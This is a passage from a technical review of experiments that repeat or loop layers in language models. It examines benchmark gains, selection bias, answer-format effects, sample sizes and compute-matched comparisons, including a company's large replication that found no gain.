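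These figures are not accuracies. The search needs the correct answer to know whether a path has succeeded, and a model in use does not have it. Consider a question with four choices, and suppose that changing the path only made the model pick one at random. The chance that at least one of n paths gives the right answer is

1 − (3/4)ⁿ,

which is 94% for ten paths. Real paths won't behave so randomly, since many will repeat the same wrong answer, and a mathematics problem with an open answer is much harder to hit by luck. Still, a fair comparison would give the unmodified model as many random attempts at each question and count it as solved if any of them was right.

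The result is best read as an upper limit on the gain from choosing a path for each question. A usable gain would require a program trained to pick the path from the question alone and tested on new questions.

Small changes to the hidden state can produce such reversals. Lys and colleagues traced the hidden state of one randomly chosen example with and without the loop. The two traces separated slightly inside the looped block and stayed slightly apart until the end. The researchers suggest that a shift of this size can change the answer when two choices have similar scores. If so, many different blocks could correct the answers to a few close questions and make a few others wrong, and a benchmark gain would be the number corrected minus the number made wrong. The best path could then vary from question to question even if no block had a specialized function.

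### Small broad gains and large narrow ones

No experiment on a frozen model has yet produced a gain that was both large and broad. There is fairly good evidence that repeating layers in frozen models produces small gains on many tests, typically of about a point or less when the researchers chose which block to repeat beforehand. The evidence for large gains on particular tasks is weaker. Devstral's improvement on logical deduction was measured on 50 questions and may partly reflect answer format, and Ng's arithmetic patch in GLM-4.7 has no published scores.

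The small gains also come on different tests. Most of the gains from Ng's repeated block were on long stories and competition mathematics, while MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores hardly changed. Chen and colleagues got their two largest gains for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The contrast could be due to the large difference in model size, or to the fact that only one of the methods damps the second pass. But if a second pass simply gave every model more time to reason, we would expect more overlap in which benchmarks improved.

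## When one ability improves and another declines

Repeating a layer sometimes raises one score and lowers another. Some of the few published figures come from *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, in which Ng took the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B one at a time and ran each two to eight times in a row, for a total of 448 configurations. He used the same short tests as for blocks of layers. On these, the unmodified model scored 0.8763 for arithmetic and 0.7394 for EQ-Bench.

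| Configuration | Why Ng singles it out | Arithmetic | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, run three times | Largest arithmetic gain and largest total | +0.0774 | +0.0071 |
| Layer 27, run twice | Largest EQ-Bench gain | −0.0405 | +0.0131 |

Ng concludes that repeating layers can improve arithmetic a lot, while EQ gains are small and unstable. He also points out that the repeat that helps EQ most makes arithmetic worse.

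### What 16 questions can support

Each score is an average over 16 questions, so multiplying a change by 16 gives its size in questions. Repeating layer 10 added 1.24 questions of arithmetic credit, out of the 1.98 that the unmodified model had missed. Repeating layer 27 lost 0.65 of a question. The two EQ gains were 0.11 and 0.21 of one scenario.

Changes of this size in the arithmetic score can easily come from the scoring method. The code in Ng's first post gives zero to any answer it can't convert to a whole number, and he mentions models that write the correct number followed by a stray character. One such answer lowers the average by up to 0.0625, more than the total loss from layer 27.

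The EQ figures are weaker still. The largest gain in 448 attempts was 0.0131, and the largest of many small random changes is nearly always positive. Repeating layer 33, which was not found in the sweep, raised the score by at most 0.0131 on the 16 scenarios but by 0.0945 on the validation set. These two results differ by at least 0.08, six times the largest EQ gain in the sweep.

Only one of the four differences in the table, layer 10's arithmetic gain, is large enough to take seriously, and even that may be partly due to chance because it is the best of 448 results. The sweep does not establish that repeating layer 27 improves social inference at the expense of arithmetic.

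### A scan of Qwen3-4B

Ng says that no block in small models helped across tasks. He had tried Llama models and smaller Qwen2 models before scanning Qwen2-72B, but he gives no scores for them, so his claim is hard to assess.

The hobbyist behind Austin's Nerdy Things made a check possible by scanning all 667 configurations of Qwen3-4B with Ng's own questions. The unmodified model scored 0.305 on arithmetic and 0.749 on EQ-Bench. The gains fell into three regions:

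| Repeated layers | EQ-Bench | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 7–15 | Strong gain | Moderate gain |
| 15–20 | Gain | Similar gain |
| 21–27 | Roughly unchanged | Strong gain |

Repeating two of the three regions improved both scores, and the post describes no region where one score rose and the other fell. This contradicts Ng's remark, at least for this model. Repeating layer 21 alone raised the sum of the two scores by 0.126, and repeating any one of 13 other layers also beat the unmodified model.

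The scan is no more precise than Ng's, however. A gain of 0.126 is two questions' worth of credit. The hobbyist confirmed that the model gives identical answers every time, but the scores still depend on which 16 questions happened to be on the test. The highest sum came from (14, 36), which repeats everything from layer 14 to the end of the stack, although the post also says that repeating layers from 30 onwards produces garbage. To save time, the program stopped testing a configuration if its first two arithmetic answers were both garbage. It would therefore probably have missed one of the trade-offs in question, where repeating a block ruins arithmetic but spares social inference.

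The order of the regions also varies between models. In Qwen3-4B, the EQ gains lie earlier in the stack than the strongest arithmetic gains. In Qwen3.5-27B, the best single layer for arithmetic was layer 10, and the best for EQ on the larger test was layer 33. If each ability had a fixed place in the stack, we would expect two models from related families to have the same order, though noise could have reversed it in either one.

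Chen and colleagues tested a model of the same size on many more questions. They ran damped loops over four-layer blocks at 16 positions in Qwen3-4B-Base, and looping raised the average over 16 tasks at 13 of those positions. Blocks that help on average are evidently not hard to find in this small model, but scores on some tasks can fall even when the average rises.

Their results by subject on MMLU give some idea of those losses. With layers 17 to 19 looped, six subjects gained several points each while the average over all 57 barely changed, so the other 51 must have lost about 0.6 points on average. Chen and colleagues describe small losses spread over the easier subjects. But leaving out the six best subjects always leaves a lower average, so random variation would produce a similar pattern. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, the instruction-tuned version of the model improved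 in 14 of 30 subjects, stayed the same in ten and declined slightly in six.

### Inputs the later layers never received in training

If a decline is real, the simplest explanation is that repetition gives the later layers hidden states unlike those in training, which is also why plain repetition does harm in general. Some tasks may tolerate this better than others. If so, any change to the hidden states of the same size should lower the declining task's score by about as much, largely regardless of its direction.

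The equal-sized noise that Lys and colleagues substituted for the loop's change provides such a test. Looping with their uniform rule lowered four scores:

| Model and benchmark | Change with looping, in points | Change with noise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC-Easy | −0.29 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Easy | −0.38 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | −0.55 | −0.76 |

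In three of the four cases, noise did at least as much damage as the loop, as one would expect if unfamiliar inputs caused the decline. But all of these changes are smaller than the standard error of a single score, so the experiment would need many more questions to be convincing.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, looping layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-4B-Base came with small losses on easier MMLU subjects but slightly improved perplexity on LAMBADA, from 4.25 to 4.19. This is evidence against attributing the losses to unfamiliar inputs, which should also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. When the mismatch is severe, the damage isn't selective. Looping all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B lowered the 16-task average by 27.73 points, even with damping.

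A more decisive test would freeze the repeated block and briefly train only the layers after it on ordinary text. If the lost ability returned, and improved more than it did in an unrepeated model given the same training, the cause of the loss would be the later layers' unfamiliarity with the new hidden states.

### A repeated change that drowns out other information

A second pass could also harm a task without damaging the information the task needs. Each layer works on a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so growth in one direction reduces the share of everything else.

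Suppose a hidden state has only two components, 3 units that the block added and 4 units that some other task needs. Its length is 5. If normalization rescales the state to length 1, the next layer receives 0.6 and 0.8. If a second pass adds another 3 units in the same direction, the state becomes (6, 4), its length is 7.2, and the next layer receives 0.83 and 0.55. The residual stream still carries all 4 units for the other task, but the next layer receives them about 30% weaker.

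Keeping the whole hidden state at a fixed length doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks both components by the same factor. Rescaling (6, 4) to length 5 gives (4.16, 2.77), which the next layer still receives as (0.83, 0.55). In Qwen3-1.7B, the rescaling that failed to restore performance after three undamped passes also lowered the average score after two passes, from about 56.1 to 52.3, but Chen and colleagues did not test the balance between components.

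To test that balance, one could train a simple classifier to read the information that the declining task needs from the hidden state after the block. If the classifier still worked after repetition, the information would be intact. One could then shrink only the component that had grown, restoring the original proportions, and check whether performance on the task recovered.

If each pass adds to the same component, the declining score should keep falling as the number of passes increases. Ng's sweep covered two to eight passes, so it could test this, but he gives exact figures only for the two winning configurations and shows the rest as coloured grids.

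### A lost format instead of a lost ability

The model may still be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the required form. IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction following, was the only score that fell in RYS-XLarge. According to a summary of the thread by xlayn, Devstral-24B got better at mathematical and causal reasoning but worse at instruction following and code generation. The decline in code generation is uncertain because xlayn's earlier test of 50 programming tasks showed a small gain.

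Ng saw more extreme failures when he chatted with rearranged models. Some stuttered or got stuck repeating themselves. One proposed acting like cowboys and then produced pages of "hahaha". Ng compares these failures to specific neurological deficits and suggests that doubling a "creativity" circuit may have disrupted a circuit for social appropriateness. The chats are poor evidence for this because a model stuck in a loop will fail any test with written answers, whatever ability the test is meant to measure.

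As with Devstral's logical deduction score, comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers would help distinguish a weakened ability from a broken answer format. If only the written score declines, the ability is probably intact. Lys and colleagues used probabilities for their multiple-choice benchmarks, so a broken answer format can't explain the four losses in the table above.

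When a model writes out its answers, the rule for reading them can determine which method appears to help. The damped loop's MMLU gain in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct appeared only under a flexible rule. Chen and colleagues found that a loop based on Heun's method instead gained 0.53 points under exact matching and nothing under the flexible rule.

### Two abilities in the same layers

Finally, two tasks may use the same layers but need different amounts of processing. For example, social inference might need only one pass through those layers, while arithmetic benefits from a second. The second pass would then harm social inference by the same process that helps arithmetic, and repairing the later layers or the answer format would not fully remove the conflict.

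Two tasks may use the same layers but work best with different settings. Varying the number or strength of passes through one block, and finding the best setting for each task, would test this explanation. xlayn's claim that mathematics and emotional judgement benefit from different numbers of passes would fit it. The claim also appears in *I replicated David Ng's RYS method on consumer AMD GPUs* (2026). Scores for both tasks at one, two and three passes, on enough questions, would be good evidence for the explanation.

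*One Model, Two Paths* (Shen, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports a related conflict in models trained further to work both with and without a loop through the middle layers. Both modes use the same weights, and training only for better looped predictions could make the ordinary ones worse. Training on both outputs together greatly reduced this harm, and the looped model kept its advantage over a model given ordinary further training. Although this conflict is between two ways of running a model rather than two abilities, it shows that shared weights can cause a trade-off.

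Han and colleagues found that the neurons most important for different kinds of task lie largely in the same layers. To try to separate two abilities within a layer of a frozen model, an experimenter could run the layer twice but, on the second pass, keep only the contributions of neurons important for arithmetic. If the arithmetic gain remained and the loss in the other ability disappeared, the two abilities would share layers but use different neurons within them.

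### Removing memorised text from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated abilities within layers by editing weights rather than repeating layers. They measured recall, arithmetic and logical reasoning separately after a single change, which few of the repetition experiments do.

The method depends on curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error, or loss, rises when its weights move in a particular direction. A direction used for many texts has some curvature for nearly all of them. A direction used for one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage but little for anything else, so its average over a large body of text is low. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and preserve widely shared processes.

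Merullo and colleagues estimated the average from about 20 million tokens. For a weight matrix W, they found the main directions vⱼ of its inputs and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients at its output, which record how changes in the output affect the loss. The part of W that connects vⱼ to uᵢ has the size

Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strongly the gradients and inputs vary along the two directions. They kept the parts with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, they edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

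| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The arithmetic errors look like failures of calculation, not format. In a GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. The edit also did some general harm, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84.

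Arithmetic thus behaved more like recall than logical reasoning. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need narrow directions that few other tasks use. Both possibilities are a problem for experiments that use mental arithmetic to find blocks for reasoning, because a second pass through a block could improve the calculation of cube roots without improving logic.

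Although the edit changed only three layers, it also affected tasks very differently. Those layers evidently contain parts that matter for recall and arithmetic but hardly matter for logic. A scan of whole layers could miss this separation, as it could with the neurons that Han and colleagues identified.

This is only a single dissociation. Merullo and colleagues do not report an edit that damages logical reasoning but leaves recall intact, so logical reasoning may simply withstand damage better.

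### The conditions for a double dissociation

For arithmetic and social inference, a double dissociation would require two blocks, b and c, such that

Δ(arithmetic, b) ≠ 0 and Δ(EQ, b) ≈ 0,

Δ(arithmetic, c) ≈ 0 and Δ(EQ, c) ≠ 0.

It is harder to show that a score has stayed the same than that it has changed. Suppose that repetition turns a proportion d of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the two kinds of change are about equally common, the standard error of the change in score over n questions is roughly

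√(d/n).

If d is 10%, this is 7.9 percentage points for 16 questions and one point for 1,000. It therefore takes roughly 1,000 questions to show that a score has moved by no more than about two points in either direction. These should be separate from the questions used to choose the blocks, and the scoring should not depend on answer format. The two repetitions should also change the hidden state by similar amounts, or one may just be a stronger disturbance.

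None of the repetition experiments described so far meets these conditions. The closest result comes from Han and colleagues, who changed individual neurons instead of repeating layers. The scan of Qwen3-4B suggests half of the pattern. Repeating layers 21 to 27 improved arithmetic and left EQ roughly unchanged, but repeating the region that helped EQ most also improved arithmetic.

Two configurations of Qwen3.5-27B make a more promising pair. Running layer 10 three times raised the arithmetic score by 0.0774 and the EQ score by 0.0071, while running layer 33 twice raised arithmetic by 0.0179 and EQ by 0.0945. But the layer 10 results come from the 16-question tests, and the layer 33 results come from the validation set. Ng remeasured 97 single-layer configurations on the validation set, so he probably has a comparable result for layer 10. However, his post gives individual results only for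 the four configurations on the Pareto frontier.

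## How much of the gain survives larger tests and equal compute

Ng tried thousands of configurations on two tests of 16 questions each and published the best ones. A search like this produces an impressive top score even if no configuration has any real effect. A configuration that also improves results on new questions still runs more layers than the original model, and the same computation could have been used for longer answers or a larger model.

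### The best of 3,240 useless blocks

Suppose that repeating a block never changed a model's ability and only altered which questions it happened to get right. On 16 yes-or-no questions, with a 50% chance of success on each, the standard deviation of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125.

The best of many independent scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 scores, 3.2 for 1,000, and 3.5 for the 3,240 possible blocks in Qwen2-72B. Suppose repeating a block had no effect, and every block had an expected score of 0.5 on 16 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.125. The best one would still score about 3.5 × 0.125 = 0.44 above the mean, or 15 correct answers out of 16. On new questions, its expected score would drop back to 0.5. This effect is called selection bias.

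Luck had less influence on Ng's scans than on this example. His arithmetic test gives partial credit, so a typical wrong answer loses much less than a full point. If the standard deviation per question were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best useless block would gain about 0.09. Neighbouring blocks also share most of their layers, so their scores tend to be similar and the scan contains fewer independent attempts than blocks. But even if the 3,240 blocks amounted to only 100 independent ones, the best block would still score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance.

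A winner can of course have a real effect as well as good luck. If real effects and luck both follow bell curves, a block with a measured gain of g has an expected real gain of

m + r(g − m),

where m is the average gain over all blocks and r is the share of the variation between blocks that is real. With r = 1 the measured gain is correct, and with r = 0 the block is no better than average. One can estimate r by measuring the same blocks on two sets of similar questions and correlating the results. Ng measured 397 configurations of Qwen3.5-27B on both his small and his large sets, so he could calculate this correlation, though it would probably understate r because nearly all of them had already done well in the search.

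### From the search to the validation set

Ng's published figures suggest that the gain shrinks considerably on larger tests. The block (24, 35) gained 0.2104 in the search, but it is not on the validation frontier in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, which implies that it gained at most 0.1288 on the larger question sets. That is a fall of at least 0.08, or about 39%.

This is an inference, and the different mix of arithmetic questions may explain part of the fall. Remeasuring some randomly chosen blocks would separate the effect of the questions from selection bias, because only the change of questions would affect those blocks' scores.

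The frontier also has some selection bias, since Ng picked its four models from 397 candidates using their validation scores. The bias should be smaller there, because a score on 120 arithmetic questions has about 2.7 times less random error than a score on 16. An unbiased estimate for those four models would still need a third set of questions.

Ng's best defence is the leaderboard result. He writes that he never looked at IFEval, BBH, GPQA, MuSR or MMLU-Pro during development, and he calls the result "pure out-of-sample validation". He leaves MATH off this list, presumably because he had optimised for arithmetic. The defence is good because luck on 32 questions about cube roots and emotions would not carry over to different tasks, such as solving murder mysteries. The average rise of 1.14 points is therefore free of the bias in the search scores. However, it is much smaller than those scores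 might suggest, and it comes from one block in one fine-tuned model.

Some gains that vanish on a larger test are too big for selection bias alone to explain. Panuganti picked the best of twelve blocks to repeat in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gained 41 points on what appear to be 17 reasoning questions and then lost almost 6 on 250 others. If all twelve blocks were useless, the best would still gain about 18 points on the short test by chance. Panuganti suggests that repetition strengthens particular reasoning skills while disrupting broader ones, such as following instructions and formatting answers. Some of the gain may also have come from a quirk of format that earned points only on the short test.

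### A company's replication on two newer models

In October 2026, Digisensus, a company in Vilnius, tested the damped loops of Chen and colleagues, which apply only a fraction of each proposed change. It published the results on its own website as *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*. The report was not peer-reviewed, but it describes its checks in unusual detail. Chen and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro for a model with 4 billion parameters, but at most 1.14 points on any test for one with 30 billion. Digisensus wanted to know whether Qwen3.8-27B would still gain anything, and whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token, would behave like a small model.

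Most layers in both models use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text. Three passes would update this summary three times, so the program saved it before the loop and restored it before each extra pass. To check the 27B version, Digisensus ran the extra passes and discarded their results. The output matched the unmodified model's on all 735 tokens.

The same check on Flash-Next failed at first, with only 13 of 40 answers matching. A counter had stuck after the loop, so the code handled every later layer's run as a repeat and skipped writing to memory. Without the check, the experiment would have appeared to show that looping does harm.

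For the 27B model, Digisensus used all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, without examples or written reasoning, and took the answer letter the model gave the highest probability. It compared each looped version with the unmodified model using an exact McNemar test, which counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If looping had no effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either version. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

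| Configuration of Qwen3.8-27B | Change in accuracy, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, run again | −0.06 | 0.69 |
| Layers 32–35, two passes | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| Layers 32–35, three passes | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Layers 32–35, two passes, β = 0.5 | −0.47 | 0.08 |
| Layers 33–36, two passes | −0.51 | 0.06 |
| Layers 30–33, two passes | −0.59 | 0.04 |

Running the same model again changed the result on 233 questions, about 113 in one direction and 120 in the other. None of the loops helped. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.3 points for each loop, so even the best is unlikely to have a true gain of more than half a point. The apparent losses are also uncertain, since one p-value of 0.04 among five is not unusual.

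A wider scan on 2,000 questions showed the familiar pattern. Looping layers 0 to 3 lowered accuracy from 60.85% to 11.00%, close to guessing among ten options. Wide blocks did worse than narrow ones. In one comparison, plain repetition lowered accuracy by 1.95 points and damped looping lowered it by 0.60. The two best blocks gained 0.10 points, or two more correct answers.

Digisensus tried 34 loop configurations on Flash-Next, using 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The best, three passes through layers 16 to 19, gained 0.7 points, with a p-value of 0.39. On 2,000 new MMLU-Pro questions, the same loop lost 0.20 points. This is a cleaner example of shrinkage than Ng's, because the old and new questions come from the same benchmark. The loop gained 1.01 points on GPQA-Diamond, but that is two questions out of 198.

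### More willing to answer with a letter

For a while Digisensus thought it had found an improvement in Flash-Next. Looping some of the layers between 8 and 19 raised the probability of the correct letter. But Flash-Next often begins its answer with a word such as "To" instead of a letter, and looping made that opening less likely, so the probability of every letter rose, including the wrong ones. The remedy is to divide by the total probability of the ten letters:

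P(correct | letters) = P(correct) / (P(A) + P(B) + … + P(J)).

Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.40 and all ten letters together have 0.80. If looping raises these to 0.44 and 0.88, the correct letter's probability rises, but its share of the total is still 0.50. In the real test, undamped looping of layers 16 to 19 raised the total probability of the letters by 7.75 points and the corrected score by only 0.15.

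The same problem could affect other gains that may depend on answer format, such as Devstral-24B's gain in logical deduction. Chen and colleagues also found their largest gains on multiple-choice tests, and they used a lenient rule for reading the answers.

The replication does not rule out gains on other tasks or from other ways of repeating layers. It covers knowledge questions answered without written reasoning, and MMLU-Pro was also the benchmark that changed least in Ng's leaderboard result. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has the same number of layers as Qwen3.8-27B, Ng improved arithmetic and emotion estimation by repeating blocks around layer 33 without damping. Digisensus looped layer 33 in all five full runs but measured neither ability. In Flash-Next, Digisensus repeated whole blocks, whereas Chen and colleagues recommend repeating one layer at a time in such models. However, the replication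 is the largest test so far of damped loops on knowledge questions in a 27-billion-parameter model, and it found no gain.

### Placing a loop without benchmark answers

Sukthanker and Cameron avoid one source of selection bias by choosing where to loop without using benchmark questions. They instead measure how well each looped model predicts a held-out mixture of reasoning, code and chat text. Perplexity, the obvious measure, can be misleading in much the same way as the letter probabilities.

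Models trained to follow instructions tend to give too much probability to their first choice, so making them less certain can lower their perplexity without improving their predictions. Raising the softmax temperature, the number that divides all the token scores before the softmax, does this without a loop by flattening the probabilities. In Qwen3-1.7B, the loop with the lowest perplexity before any temperature adjustment reduced it by 17.1%, but raising the temperature of the unmodified model reduced it by 27.4%. When each version used its own best temperature, the looped model's perplexity was 12.2% higher than the unmodified model's. The looped model scored 59.2% on MATH-500, compared with 68.2% for the unmodified model.

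Sukthanker and Cameron therefore use calibrated perplexity,

exp(min over T of L(T)),

where L(T) is the average loss per token at temperature T. A loop now gets a better value only if it predicts the text better than flattening alone would.

To test this measure, they moved a damped loop of seven layers through Qwen3-8B, trying 17 positions. Loops starting in the first seven layers ruined the model, those starting at layers 8 to 16 helped, and later ones made no difference or did harm. Ranking the positions by calibrated perplexity closely matched ranking them by average score on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Part of this agreement comes from recognising the ruined models. Among the other 13 positions, the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for plain perplexity.

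*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), which Ng's blog post prompted, found a similar boundary in the same model. Accuracy collapsed when a block containing layers from both before and after layer 6 was repeated or skipped. But repeating layers 18 to 22 without damping raised accuracy on six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, whereas Sukthanker and Cameron's damped loops had stopped helping by that depth.

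Calibrated perplexity has the same weakness. Choosing loops by this measure improved perplexity scores in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but accuracy rose clearly only in the 8-billion-parameter model and slightly in the 32-billion one.

### Counting the cost and choosing a rival

If a model has N layers and the loop adds m layer passes for each token, the cost per token rises by a factor of

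c = (N + m)/N.

Sukthanker and Cameron measure compute as the computation per token times the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, so a shorter answer counts as less compute. Their trained loops have c between 1.25 and 1.29. On an H100 graphics card, looping made each token take 1.22 to 1.26 times as long.

They then make two comparisons. The first, at equal parameters, is with an unlooped model that received the same training on the same data in the same order, which shows whether the loop helps at all. The second, at equal compute, is with the most accurate unlooped result that uses no more compute than the looped one, picked from runs with several limits on answer length. Because they pick that result using the test questions, selection bias favors the unlooped model, which makes this a demanding test of the loop.

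Small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens and never give an answer. Looping layers may help them finish, but so does budget forcing, a rule that stops the reasoning shortly before the token limit and makes the model answer. Budget forcing adds no compute per token, so Sukthanker and Cameron also compare looped and unlooped models with budget forcing applied to both.

The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 for three Qwen3.5 models after a short fine-tune, with the unlooped score first and the looped score second.

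| Parameters | Same training | Equal compute | Equal compute, budget forcing on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2 → 48.3 | 45.1 → 48.0 | 54.8 → 57.3 |
| 4 billion | 82.7 → 82.3 | 83.4 → 82.5 | 88.2 → 87.7 |
| 9 billion | 86.5 → 85.9 | 86.4 → 85.9 | 90.2 → 90.2 |

Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gains from looping, and an unfair comparison could have reversed even that result. Budget forcing alone raised the unlooped model to about 54%, well above the looped model without budget forcing. When both used budget forcing, the looped model led again, but only on GSM8K. When both also received three times as much fine-tuning, the looped model led by 64.1% to 60.2%.

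The larger models might have failed to gain because the benchmarks were too easy for them. To check this, Sukthanker and Cameron estimated how large a gain would justify the cost. After a longer fine-tune, the unlooped 9-billion model averaged 7.9 points more than the 4-billion one on five benchmarks, including difficult ones. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of computation per token, a loop with c = 1.29 should be worth

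log 1.29 / log 2.25 × 7.9 ≈ 2.5 points,

where 2.25 is the ratio of the two models' sizes. The 4-billion model's loop changed its average by 0.0 points, give or take 1.1. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, but the benchmarks evidently could have revealed a worthwhile gain.

### Frozen models against longer answers and larger models

Adding a damped loop to the frozen Qwen3-8B raised compute by a quarter and improved its score from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500. Neither gain is statistically significant, though the GSM8K gain comes close (p = 0.06). The unmodified Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and took about 1.3 times as long as the looped model.

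A loop that used more compute significantly improved scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, but it generated tokens 1.8 times more slowly than the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-14B was faster than this loop and beat it on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, though not on GSM8K. The extra time could instead go to self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several sampled answers. On MATH-500, looping took 1.7 times as long and added less than one point, while self-consistency and Qwen3-14B each added four to five.

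Training can also produce the gain that seemed to come from looping. Without training, one loop raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.7% to 92.0%. Sukthanker and Cameron then trained the model with and without the loop on 33 million tokens. Both versions improved, and the difference between them shrank to less than one point on every benchmark.

They conclude that adding a loop after the original training is worthwhile only for a small model whose parameter count cannot grow, for example on a phone. After the short fine-tune, the unlooped 4-billion-parameter model scores 83%, compared with 48% for the looped 0.8-billion-parameter one. The larger model is only 1.4 times slower per token but needs about five times as much memory.

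This conclusion may not apply to better loop designs. In *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) let each repeated layer draw directly on the outputs of recent passes. After the same fine-tuning, their looped Qwen3-4B averaged 45.8% on five mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.6% for the unlooped model. The loop doubled the computation per token, to roughly that of an unlooped model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 42.9%. Looped models of 8 and 30 billion parameters also outperformed their unlooped fine-tuned versions. These models learned to use the loop, so the result doesn't support repeating layers in a frozen model, but it is evidence against a general rule that loops stop being worthwhile above about a billion parameters.

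### What a convincing test needs

At a minimum, the experimenter should use one set of questions to choose the block and every other setting, then test that choice on new questions. Some of the new questions should be of the same kind as the old, to measure how much the gain shrinks, and others should come from different benchmarks, to measure how well it transfers. If several blocks reach the final test, the experimenter should report the results for all of them and correct for the number of blocks tested.

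The test must also be large enough to detect a small gain. The p-values from Digisensus imply that looping changed about a tenth of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. At that rate, an experimenter needs about 8,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point at the usual 5% significance level, and about 900 for a gain of three points. Both versions should answer the same questions, and the unmodified model should run at least twice to show how much scores vary without looping. Sukthanker and Cameron found that grouping questions differently could move a MATH-500 score by up to 1.2 points.

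Before any of this, the modified program should reproduce the original model exactly when it discards the results of the extra passes. The scoring should distinguish choosing better answers from giving an answer more often, and both versions should get any easy fix for missing answers, such as budget forcing. A claim about a particular block also needs a comparison with other blocks of the same length, because the gain could come from extra computation anywhere in the middle of the model.

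To show that repeating layers is worth the extra compute, an experiment needs an unlooped baseline that uses the same amount of compute. For models trained with repeated layers, the match can be exact. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with a larger ordinary one that also makes 72 layer passes per token. For a frozen model, the practical baselines are longer answers, a vote over several answers, and the next larger model in the same family. If the memory limit rules out a larger model, the experimenter should state that limit and still run the other two baselines.

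## Models trained to reuse their layers

A loop in a frozen model may fail only because the repeated layers never received their own output as input during training. Training a model to loop removes that explanation. It also allows better controls, because experimenters can train looped and ordinary models on the same text and match them in parameters or computation. These experiments can show which tasks benefit when a model learns to reuse its layers, but not how an ordinary model divides up its work.

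### A core that can run any number of times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of 3.5 billion parameters with three groups of layers. Two opening layers, P, turn the text x into hidden states. Four core layers, R, then run r times, and two closing layers, C, turn the result into a prediction p:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

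sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

Unlike a repeated block in Ng's experiments, the core receives the encoded text, e, on every pass along with its own last output, so it always has access to the question. Starting from random noise encourages the core to reach the same state from any starting point. With 32 loops, the eight layers make 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer passes.

In training, the program drew a random number of loops for each sequence, usually below the average but occasionally far above it. The closing layers therefore had to learn to work with the core's output after few loops or many, unlike the later layers of a frozen model, which get no such training. To save memory, the program computed weight updates from only the last eight loops.

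Geiping and colleagues trained their model on 800 billion tokens, then ran it with different numbers of loops. The scores below are percentages, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Benchmark | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 28.2 | 35.4 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
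| ARC-Challenge | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Geiping and colleagues conclude that scores level off after fewer loops on easy tasks than on hard ones. Scores on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, barely improve after eight loops. MMLU scores barely change over the first eight loops and rise most between eight and 16. On GSM8K, the model scores zero with one loop and 35% or 42% with 32, depending on how the scoring program reads the answers. A version with averaged weights reached 47% with 64 loops.

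With a single loop, this model scores close to chance on most tests, and its one-loop score on SciQ fell from 54.1% to 47.1% between 180 and 800 billion tokens of training. It had learned to spread nearly all its work over several loops, including the recall of simple facts, so a low score after one loop does not prove that a task needs reasoning.

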